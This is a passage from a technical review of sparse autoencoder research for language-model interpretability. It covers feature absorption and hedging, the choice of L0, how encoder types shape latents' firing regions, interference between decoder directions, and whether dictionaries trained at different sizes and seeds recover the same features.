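To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first allow for ordinary splits. They classify tokens using one latent, then two, and so on, and accept each added latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no accepted latent fires, and estimate the effect of removing each remaining latent. A token counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible for it has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter.

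The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some of their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Mean absorption rates reached about 0.35, and they rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell.

The rate of 0.35 could be too low or too high. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the letter jointly or the main latent still fires weakly. But Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated its false positives, and there is reason to expect some. The cosine threshold is barely above the 0.021 typical of random directions in this space, so about one random direction in nine would pass. Removing a latent for a whole word might also impair spelling only because the model loses track of the word. The experiment on "short" ruled this out by removing the probe's direction, but the general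 measure includes no such step. The measure also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter to another token. It covers only first letters, and other concepts may have quite different rates.

### Dogs and labradors

The sparsity penalty alone can produce absorption. Suppose "dog" is present in 10% of inputs and "labrador" in 2%, and every labrador is a dog. The network represents them by two perpendicular unit directions, d and l, each with strength 1. The activation is d for 8% of inputs and d + l for 2%.

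If each feature has its own latent, a labrador activates both. The expected sum of latent values is

0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.12.

Now turn the labrador latent to point along d + l, and let the dog latent stay silent on labradors. Because decoder directions have length one, the labrador latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild d + l, and the expected sum is

0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.108.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the second has the lower loss. The second averages 0.10 active latents, down from 0.12, so it would also have the lower loss under an L0 penalty.

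An encoder with only one row of weights per latent can still implement a dog latent with an exception for labradors. The row d − l is enough, since its dot product is 1 with d and 0 with d + l. Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the labrador latent points along l + δd, the dog latent has to supply only 1 − δ on labradors, and the two values add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

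Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could fire only alongside another. When the general feature also varied in strength, its latent switched off only partly, with a typical value falling from 1 to 0.22. Even when the specific feature fired alone 5% of the time, the general latent's value fell to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

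Absorption also changes the angles between decoder directions. The features d and l are perpendicular, but the absorbing labrador latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog latent. A poodle latent formed in the same way would have a similarity of 0.5 with the labrador latent. A dictionary could therefore contain a tight cluster of dog breeds even if the network stored every feature at right angles to the others. The effect is strong here only because d and l have equal strength. Two latents that each had a similarity of 0.12 with a shared direction, as the "short" latent does, would have a similarity of about 0.014 with each other, which is no more than chance.

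If several breeds appear in one input, the penalty can have the opposite effect, so that a single "dog" latent fires in place of all the breed latents. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) also calls this absorption, although here the specific latents are the ones that fail to fire. With k breeds present, using the single latent means k − 1 fewer active latents. If it misses a component of length α from each breed, it adds α²k to the squared error. The single latent therefore gives a lower total loss when the weight of an L0 penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

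### A condition on every optimal dictionary

Dorrell obtains both splitting and absorption from one general result. He considers the best possible dictionary and code for the original loss, with its penalty on the sum of latent values, and ignores the encoder. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. By considering changes that mix a little of the other latents' activity into latent d, he derives the condition

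−cos θ_d ∈ conv{ z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }.

On the left, cos θ_d lists the cosine similarities between latent d's direction and all the decoder directions. On the right, z̄ is the code for one input minus the average code, with each entry divided by the absolute value of its own minimum. The convex hull, written conv, is the set of all weighted averages of these points, taken only from inputs on which latent d is off. So the angles between latent d and the other latents have to match how those latents activate when d is off.

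The condition is easier to use for two latents. Let r be the second latent's value divided by its average over all inputs. Then 1 − cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values r takes while the first latent is off.

If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so r is always 0. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that fires only when another is active, unless their directions are identical.

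After absorption, the dog latent no longer fires on labradors, and r for the labrador latent is 1/0.02 = 50. The permitted range for 1 − cos θ becomes 0 to 50, and the pair passes because its value is 0.29. It also passes with the roles reversed, where the range is 0 to 12.5.

Splitting also restores mutual exclusion, by dropping "dog" and giving each breed its own latent. Dorrell describes absorption as the same solution with a leftover category, which in this example would be "a dog of any breed without its own latent". Mutually exclusive latents satisfy the condition when their directions are perpendicular, if all of them are sometimes off. If all of them are off on at least half the inputs, they satisfy it whatever the angles between their directions.

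A network could therefore represent both "base64" and its subtypes, and a good dictionary would still omit the general concept. Dorrell's result explains why splitting is poor evidence that a network has no hierarchy. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already mentioned splitting as a reason to expect that latents would be interpretable but that there would be no clear evidence they are the "true features".

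### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He ran about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the SAE's training data, through the model and kept the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens. None of the 14 million pairs of these latents violated the condition. He also found no violations among the 77 million pairs he got with a lower cutoff, or in sets of up to 100 latents.

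The pairwise test is easy to pass, as Dorrell acknowledges. The quantity 1 − cos θ is at most 2, but a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens has an r of about 200 when it fires. If it fires once while the other latent is off, the pair will normally pass. A labrador latent that fired together with "dog" on 324 of 325 occasions would still pass. The result therefore shows that none of these latents is strictly nested inside another in this sample, but not how many are nearly nested. A list of human concepts would contain many strictly nested pairs, so their absence still fits the theory.

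The SAE produced violations when applied to activations it was not trained on. Layers 7 and 9 had none, layer 10 had 3, layer 6 had 22 and layer 4 had 146. These counts are small compared with the millions of pairs, and a few latents account for many of the violations. One latent is involved in 18 of the 22 at layer 6. At layer 8 it fires on 6–38% of the tokens at each of the first 40 positions in a passage, but at layer 6 it fires on all of them, so any latent active only near the start of a passage becomes nested inside it.

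Changing the kind of text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. A latent that responds to foreign words in English text fires so widely in French that a latent for "as" and "like" never fires without it. In code, a latent for stray spaces fires on all the indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text fires only there. Dorrell suggests the condition as a quick way to check whether a dictionary suits a given dataset.

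His conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them all and still be poor. He tested sets larger than pairs only for 25 latents per dataset, chosen because they came closest to failing when tested in pairs. The theory also leaves out the encoder and assumes the original penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs too, so it also occurs outside the designs the theory covers, but the exact condition may not apply there.

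### Opposite pairs

The same theory explains why some latents that fire often come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Sun and colleagues, whose work Dorrell discusses, found such pairs for Gemma 2, with each latent firing on 10–50% of tokens. The pairs disappear if latents can take negative values.

Dorrell solves the case where the data vary along a single line. Suppose a quantity is 0, 1 or 2, each on a third of inputs. If the offset b is 0, one latent can represent the quantity, and its average value is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. If b is 1, two latents are needed, one pointing up and one pointing down, but their values add up to only 2/3 on average. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median, with one latent representing the values above it and the other the values below. If more than half of the inputs have the lowest value, that value is the median and one latent is enough.

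Neither latent in such a pair can fire on more than half the inputs, which agrees with the upper end of the range Sun and colleagues saw. Two opposite latents may therefore be halves of one variable. This could also explain the few opposite pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary, such as left and right, though nobody appears to have checked whether those pairs fire often enough.

### Does splitting ever stop?

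As on the circle, a single latent that points straight at an input has a smaller value than the total of two that reconstruct it together. With no limit on the number of latents, the best dictionary therefore has one for every ray of data (a straight line outwards from the offset b). Inputs on the same ray can use the same latent, and inputs closer to b than half the penalty weight need none. When Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four were ever active, one for each arm.

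In the labrador example there are just two rays, d and d + l, so splitting ends with absorption. Most features can combine more freely. Suppose two independent features with perpendicular directions are each present in 10% of inputs. With one latent each, the expected total is 0.2. A third latent for the 1% of inputs that have both would lower it to

0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.194.

This mechanism explains a warning from Demian Till, who gives the example of a dictionary that has latents for "red" and "triangle" and adds one for "red triangle". Features that vary in strength produce more rays, because each ratio of strengths gives a different direction. Real activations hardly ever lie on exactly the same ray, so in the limit the dictionary has close to one latent per activation. A larger dictionary will keep finding finer distinctions whether or not the network uses them.

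### Too few latents

Narrow dictionaries avoid some of this but have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, a latent for one feature can lower the squared error by including part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose dogs and labradors share a single latent. If it points along d, it misses l on 2% of inputs, giving an average squared error of 0.020. The best direction is tilted about 13 degrees towards l, which lowers the error to 0.015. The labrador component of this direction is nearly a quarter as large as the dog component. When the researchers trained a single latent on two features with the same 20% overlap, they also found a component of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it, because the tilted latent fires no more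 often than a correct one. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent gains a negative component instead.

Absorption and hedging differ in most respects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
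| What changes in the general latent | Encoder | Encoder and decoder |

The opposite effects of width mean that no single dictionary size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, suffer more from hedging because their inner portions are narrow dictionaries. (They and the design that Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tree SAE* both build a hierarchy into training.)

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the parts that the new latents represent. The old directions shifted along the new ones by more than chance. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to CSS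 style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link style sheets.

That example fits hedging well, but the general measure could also pick up other changes. If twelve latents tile a circle and a thirteenth joins them, its neighbours will move away from it even though there is only one feature. Shi and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that networks can merge correlated features themselves. A mixed latent would then describe the network correctly.

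### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features together if L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with five artificial features, two of which were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

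In a larger test, the data had 50 features with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct directions under the same limit. When an SAE can use only five latents for about eleven active features, its error is lower if each latent also includes some of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is below the true value. Ranking SAEs by their error at a fixed L0, a standard comparison, could therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

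Setting L0 too high is also harmful, but less so than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 all of them were affected. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

Real activations may not have a true L0, or number of active features. That number is well defined if each feature is a single direction, but an SAE can represent a point on a circle exactly with either one latent or two. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this as a guide to choosing L0 for language models. For Gemma 2 2B, this method gave the L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

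If they are right, some of the geometry in published dictionaries comes from the choice of L0. When L0 is too low, latents for features that tend to occur together share components, which brings their directions closer. This would produce some of the match between firing and direction that Li and colleagues measured in a dictionary with an L0 of 41. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries with several values of L0 for the same layer, so someone could repeat the measurement on them to see whether the match weakens as L0 rises.

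## How much does the choice of autoencoder decide what is found?

Before training an SAE, researchers choose several settings, including L0, the rule that turns the encoder's dot products into latent values, and whether the encoder and decoder share weights. These choices can change what a dictionary's latents mean and the angles between its vectors, even when the network, the text and the reconstruction error stay about the same.

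### Each encoder as a projection

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule geometrically. The encoder first computes a score for each latent, the dot product plus the constant. The nonlinearity then projects the list of scores onto a fixed set, meaning it replaces the list with the closest point in that set. For a ReLU SAE, the set contains every list without negative entries. For a TopK SAE, the lists must also have at most k nonzero entries.

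Suppose three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3. ReLU returns 0.9, 0.5 and 0, while TopK with k = 1 returns 0.9, 0 and 0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 is the sum of a ReLU, which keeps the 0.3 by which the top score exceeds the threshold, and a step function, which adds the 0.6 back. The step function is also a projection, onto the corners of a cube. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a parallel account that derives each rule from a sparsity penalty. The penalty is on the sum of latent values for ReLU and on the number of active latents for JumpReLU and TopK.

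The activation function determines a latent's firing region, the set of model activations on which the latent's value is above zero. A ReLU latent fires wherever its score is positive, so its firing region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Either kind of latent can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

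A TopK latent fires only if its score is among the k highest. If the encoder adds no constants, the ranking depends only on the activation's direction from the offset b, so the latent's firing region is a wedge with its tip at b, or several such wedges when k is above 1. This suits concepts that lie in different directions from b, whatever their distance from it. BatchTopK latents also compete during training, but a global threshold then replaces the competition, so each latent's firing region becomes a half-space.

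### Six clusters in a plane

Hindupur and colleagues tested these shapes on artificial data. They placed six round clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the centre, and treated each cluster as a concept. A flat boundary can separate any outer cluster from the other five. But the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-space that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

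The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A half-space that points directly at an inner cluster also includes both of its outer neighbours, so only a third of the points it contains belong to the inner cluster and F1 is exactly 0.5. Turning the boundary by 30 degrees would exclude one neighbour and raise F1 to about 0.67. The half-space shape explains why these latents could not isolate an inner cluster, but the trained latents still scored below the best F1 that shape allows.

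The TopK result fits the theory less well. TopK should suit these clusters because they differ in angle, but its latents did rather poorly on both kinds. One likely reason is that k was at least 4, while two or three directions are enough to reconstruct any point in the plane. At the denser settings, TopK used two latents as a pair of axes for all the data. The shape of a firing region limits which clusters a latent can pick out, but the loss rewards reconstruction, which may not require latents to separate the clusters.

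All the SAEs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so the usual plot of error against sparsity would not have shown these differences. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, goes further and claims that if a concept lies outside an encoder's geometric bounds, "the latent unit will never activate for it". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the ReLU latents did fire on the inner cluster but also fired on its neighbours.

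A different experiment varied the number of dimensions each concept needs. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and each had about the same total variance. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so a k just large enough for the 6-dimensional cluster was too small for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and stayed above 80% for nearly all of them.

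### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both kinds of data. Each latent has a prototype, a point pᵢ in activation space, and the encoder measures how far the activation is from each prototype:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − p₁‖², −λ‖x − p₂‖², …)

Sparsemax maps its input to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, and λ is 1, the code is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If λ is 10, only the nearest latent fires. Training adjusts λ, and the number of active latents can differ from one activation to the next. A latent fires in a patch around its prototype, and the positions of the neighbouring prototypes determine the patch's edges.

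SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on the inner and outer clusters. They also had an F1 of 1 for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On DINOv2 activations for ten image classes, SpaDE had the best single latent for every class, and a few were perfect, including those for English springer spaniels and petrol pumps.

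These tests favour SpaDE because the concepts were mutually exclusive. Each activation belonged to one cluster, and SpaDE's encoder, which uses distances to prototypes, is close to a clustering method. A language model's activation usually reflects many concepts at once. Twenty independent features that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations, each with its own location. Hindupur and colleagues prove that SpaDE's code format can express any ordinary sparse sum if one rescales the data and adds a zero vector to the dictionary, but the proof doesn't show that a distance-based encoder would find those codes.

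SpaDE has so far reconstructed language-model activations poorly. When Bhalla and colleagues trained it on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, well below the 85% they required for their main analysis. Its latents can also become too specialised, and on the artificial data they split one cluster in two. SpaDE's latent values always sum to 1, so each value gives the latent's share of a mixture rather than the strength of a feature, and the latent's decoder vector is better understood as a location than as a direction.

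Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight types of SAE, including SpaDE and a variant of it, on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activation jumps between one move and the next. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, the score based on raw activations ranked the illegal move higher about 68% of the time. Measuring the jump in the code instead gave better results for several SAEs. The best, at about 75%, was the Gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Shi and colleagues note that when the two calculations share weights, this encoder is a form of JumpReLU, which means its latents fire on half-spaces. The type of SAE clearly affected detection on this task, but the design with the most flexible regions did not perform best.

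### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

The F1 ceiling for the inner clusters applies to latents taken one at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ask what several latents can do together. They define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and compare it with the region where all the chosen latents fire. The match can have three levels of strictness:

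- Detection: all the chosen latents fire on every example of the concept, though they may also fire on other inputs.
- Separation: they detect the concept, and on every other input in the data at least one of them is silent.
- Approximation: their joint region matches the concept throughout the space, including places where there are no data, up to a small error.

A ReLU latent that points directly at an inner cluster detects it but doesn't separate it from its outer neighbours. If the boundaries of two latents are rotated 30 degrees in opposite directions, each latent fires on the inner cluster and a different outer neighbour, so they fire together only on the inner cluster. Each latent has an F1 of about 0.67 on its own, but the pair can separate the inner cluster almost perfectly.

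Zhang and colleagues prove when this is possible for ReLU latents. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. One latent can separate a concept if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of everything else. Several latents can separate it together if and only if its hull contains none of the other inputs and no point that they approach arbitrarily closely. The inner cluster meets only the second condition, so separating it takes several latents. No number of ReLU latents can separate the three outer clusters as a single concept, because their hull is a triangle that contains the inner cluster.

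Approximation is harder in high dimensions. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the guaranteed error with m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving that error takes about 1.4 times as many latents in a plane, but 32 times as many in 11 dimensions. These theorems show how well some set of latents could approximate the concept, but not whether training would find that set.

Combining latents often helped in trained SAEs. On artificial data with a surrounded concept, a ReLU SAE's F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. But needing several latents is weak evidence that a concept has a complicated shape, because a combination can also make up for a badly placed dictionary. On an easier concept that one well-placed latent could separate perfectly, one ReLU SAE scored 0.475 with its best latent and 0.996 with three.

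Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 concepts in real image and text embeddings. ReLU SAEs did best with more than one latent for 13 of them, but the best overall score for 12 of the 15 came from a single TopK latent. This supports the wedge theory better than the six clusters did, because competing latents can give a TopK latent boundaries that a ReLU latent lacks.

The results for language models are less clear-cut. The researchers examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs and tests, using the task of identifying a token's first letters. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to respond to a B near the start of the token or of a word inside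 it.

These latents rarely preserved the hierarchy of prefixes either. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", but the firing region for the longer prefix lay strictly inside the region for the shorter one in only 0.8% of about 58,000 such pairs. The positions of the encoder's boundaries alone can also create an apparent family of general and specific latents. In an artificial dataset of overlapping clusters with no hierarchy, the joint regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outward neighbours, whereas coverage in the other direction was only 70–73%.

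### When overlap matters

Firing regions also affect how we should interpret the angles between decoder directions. If two latents never fire on the same input, the overlap between their directions has no effect on any reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. When latents 1 and 2 fire together, the squared length of their combined contribution is

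‖z₁w₁ + z₂w₂‖² = z₁² + z₂² + 2z₁z₂(w₁·w₂).

The last term comes from overlap. Effective interference is the average of z₁z₂(w₁·w₂) over all inputs, which equals the overlap (the cosine similarity) times the rate of joint firing times the joint magnitude. Joint magnitude is the average of z₁z₂ on the inputs where both latents fire. The top two rows below are invented pairs, and the last is the pair from the earlier absorption example.

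| Pair | Overlap | Rate of joint firing | Joint magnitude | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely aligned, rarely together | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Nearly perpendicular, often together | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.005 |
| "Dog" and "labrador" after absorption | 0.71 | 0 | – | 0 |

The nearly perpendicular pair interferes two and a half times as much as the closely aligned pair. "Dog" and "labrador" overlap the most but do not interfere at all, because the dog latent does not activate on labradors. A map based on cosine similarity would rank the three pairs in the reverse order of their interference.

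Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative values destructive, but these terms refer only to whether the contributions lengthen or shorten the combined vector. A constructive pair may still make the reconstruction worse. The measure also depends on the dictionary, so splitting one latent into two changes the values even if the network stays the same.

### Four ways to cope with overlap

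Overlap causes trouble for the encoder. Take two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and an activation that contains each direction with strength 1. If the encoder reuses the decoder directions as its own rows, an arrangement called weight tying, each latent gets a score of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Costa and Tolooshams identify four ways for an SAE to bring this back to 1:

- Turning the directions apart. At right angles, neither latent contributes to the other's score.
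- Adding a constant. Subtracting 0.3 corrects the score when the other latent has its usual value of 1, but if that value is 2, the score is still 1.3.
- Changing the gain. Multiplying the encoder row by 1/1.3, or about 0.77, also corrects the typical case.
- Untying the weights. The encoder can use a row whose dot product is 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the other's, which works for all values of the pair. Other combinations of active latents would need other rows, so in practice a single row is a compromise.

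A tied SAE with no constants or adjustable gains can only turn the directions apart. Costa and Tolooshams show that after one small training step of size η, on an input where just these two latents fire, an overlap of ρ becomes approximately

ρ(1 − 2η‖z₁w₁ − z₂w₂‖²).

The overlap between two latents shrinks a little each time they fire together, so latents that never fire together aren't pushed apart in this way. This effect works against the sparsity penalty, which discourages having two perpendicular latents that always fire together.

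The test used TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with about 40 to 46 active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between dictionary directions rose, while the total squared effective interference, which measures the overlap that affects reconstructions, fell from its peak.

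In tied SAEs without constants or gains, the pairs of features that fired together most often and most strongly ended up nearly at right angles. With constants, gains or untied weights, many such pairs pointed in more similar directions. In the untied SAEs, the absolute values of the interference terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. The tied TopK SAE reconstructed its input less accurately, leaving 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.3% for the untied version.

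The same four-way comparison on images of handwritten digits gave a similar pattern. Independently trained SAEs from SAEBench for Pythia and Gemma 2 2B also had substantial interference, but all of them were untied, so they provide no evidence about the effect of tying. Most of the Pythia results come from a single training run per setting, but they recur across four types of SAE, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

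### Which findings hold across types?

In the Pythia experiment, the network and the text stayed fixed while the angles between co-firing latents changed, so those angles are partly a product of the autoencoder. A geometric finding from one type of SAE needs checking on others. Some published findings have had at least part of that check:

| Finding | SAEs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General latents stay silent where specific ones fire (absorption) | JumpReLU, TopK and the types in SAEBench | Recurs across types; worsens with width except in Matryoshka SAEs |
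| Curved concepts spread over more latents than necessary | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka | Holds on average across types; patch shapes differ |
| Co-firing latents lean together once the encoder has more freedom | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Holds in all four |
| Frequent latents come in opposite pairs | With and without negative latent values | Disappears when negative values are allowed |
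| Latents that fire together point in similar directions (lobes) | JumpReLU only | Untested on other types |

For curved concepts, the patch shapes differ between autoencoders as the theory of firing regions predicts. TopK latents produce wedges, and latents trained with the original penalty produce straight cuts.

The most important gap in the table is for the lobes. Li and colleagues used an untied JumpReLU dictionary, and untying is one of the changes that let latents that fire together point in more similar directions in Pythia. The lobes might therefore look weaker in a tied dictionary. They might also remain, because only latents that fire on the same token are pushed towards right angles, and Li and colleagues used much longer blocks of text. The steep spectrum of decoder directions has slightly better support because it also appears in the DINOv2 dictionary, but the network and the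 data changed there along with the autoencoder.

Agreement across types of autoencoder can rule out a quirk of one encoder, but the types in the table could still share an artefact because they all reconstruct activations by adding up directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions with frozen random directions stay competitive with trained ones. Researchers have also checked for the weekday circle without using an SAE, and it appears when they plot the principal components of the model's activations.

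## Do larger dictionaries and repeated training runs find the same features?

If latents were a network's own units, two dictionaries trained independently on the same activations should contain the same latents. A larger dictionary might add units missing from a smaller one, but it should keep the smaller one's units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and concludes that SAEs do not find such a set. According to a newer theory, SAEs get closer to such a set as they grow.

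Agreement between SAEs would not by itself prove that their latents are the network's units. SAEs trained with the same loss share the same biases, so two of them could both give the word "short" its own latent and leave the same gap in the latent for S. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be the correct list of the network's units.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

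*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares dictionaries of different sizes using a method called stitching, which adds single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The researchers trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. If the error falls when a latent is added, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

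Testing every combination of latents would take too long, but cosine similarity provides a shortcut. When added to the smaller SAE, latents whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in its dictionary mostly lowered its error, and the others mostly raised it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 when this latent fires and 2.70 when it doesn't, while the larger SAE's error rises only half as much. Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

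The remaining 879 latents outnumber all the latents in the smaller dictionary, so some of the smaller dictionary's latents must have several counterparts. Feature splitting explains part of this. But some latents in the larger dictionary resemble several from the smaller one at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, but the best threshold there was 0.4, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest counterpart would count as new in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

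Novel latents are no evidence against a fixed list of features, since a small dictionary cannot hold a long list. Latents that combine several features are harder to reconcile with a fixed list. To look for them, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

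The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

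These results show that directions in a large dictionary share components, but they do not show that the network computes "Einstein" from them. Absorption would also give related latents a shared component, and nearly half of the variance remains unexplained.

### Changing only the random seed

A simpler test keeps the dictionary size fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so they matched latents across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same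 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared across random seeds for an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they used nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

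Many of these orphan latents look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it fired. So a single SAE can miss interpretable latents that another run would find. On average, though, latents shared by more seeds had better descriptions.

The GPT-2 study found much more agreement, with 94% of latents having a counterpart in another SAE of the same size. This is partly because its matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions and letting several latents share one counterpart. But when Paulo and Belrose replaced one-to-one pairing with nearest neighbours, their results hardly changed. The type and size of the SAE probably matter more. The GPT-2 SAEs used the original penalty on latent values, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK, and less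 overlap in wider dictionaries.

Average similarity can make agreement look higher than a count of shared latents would. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.58, the average would be about 0.80, but only 60% of pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7. Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared initialisation.

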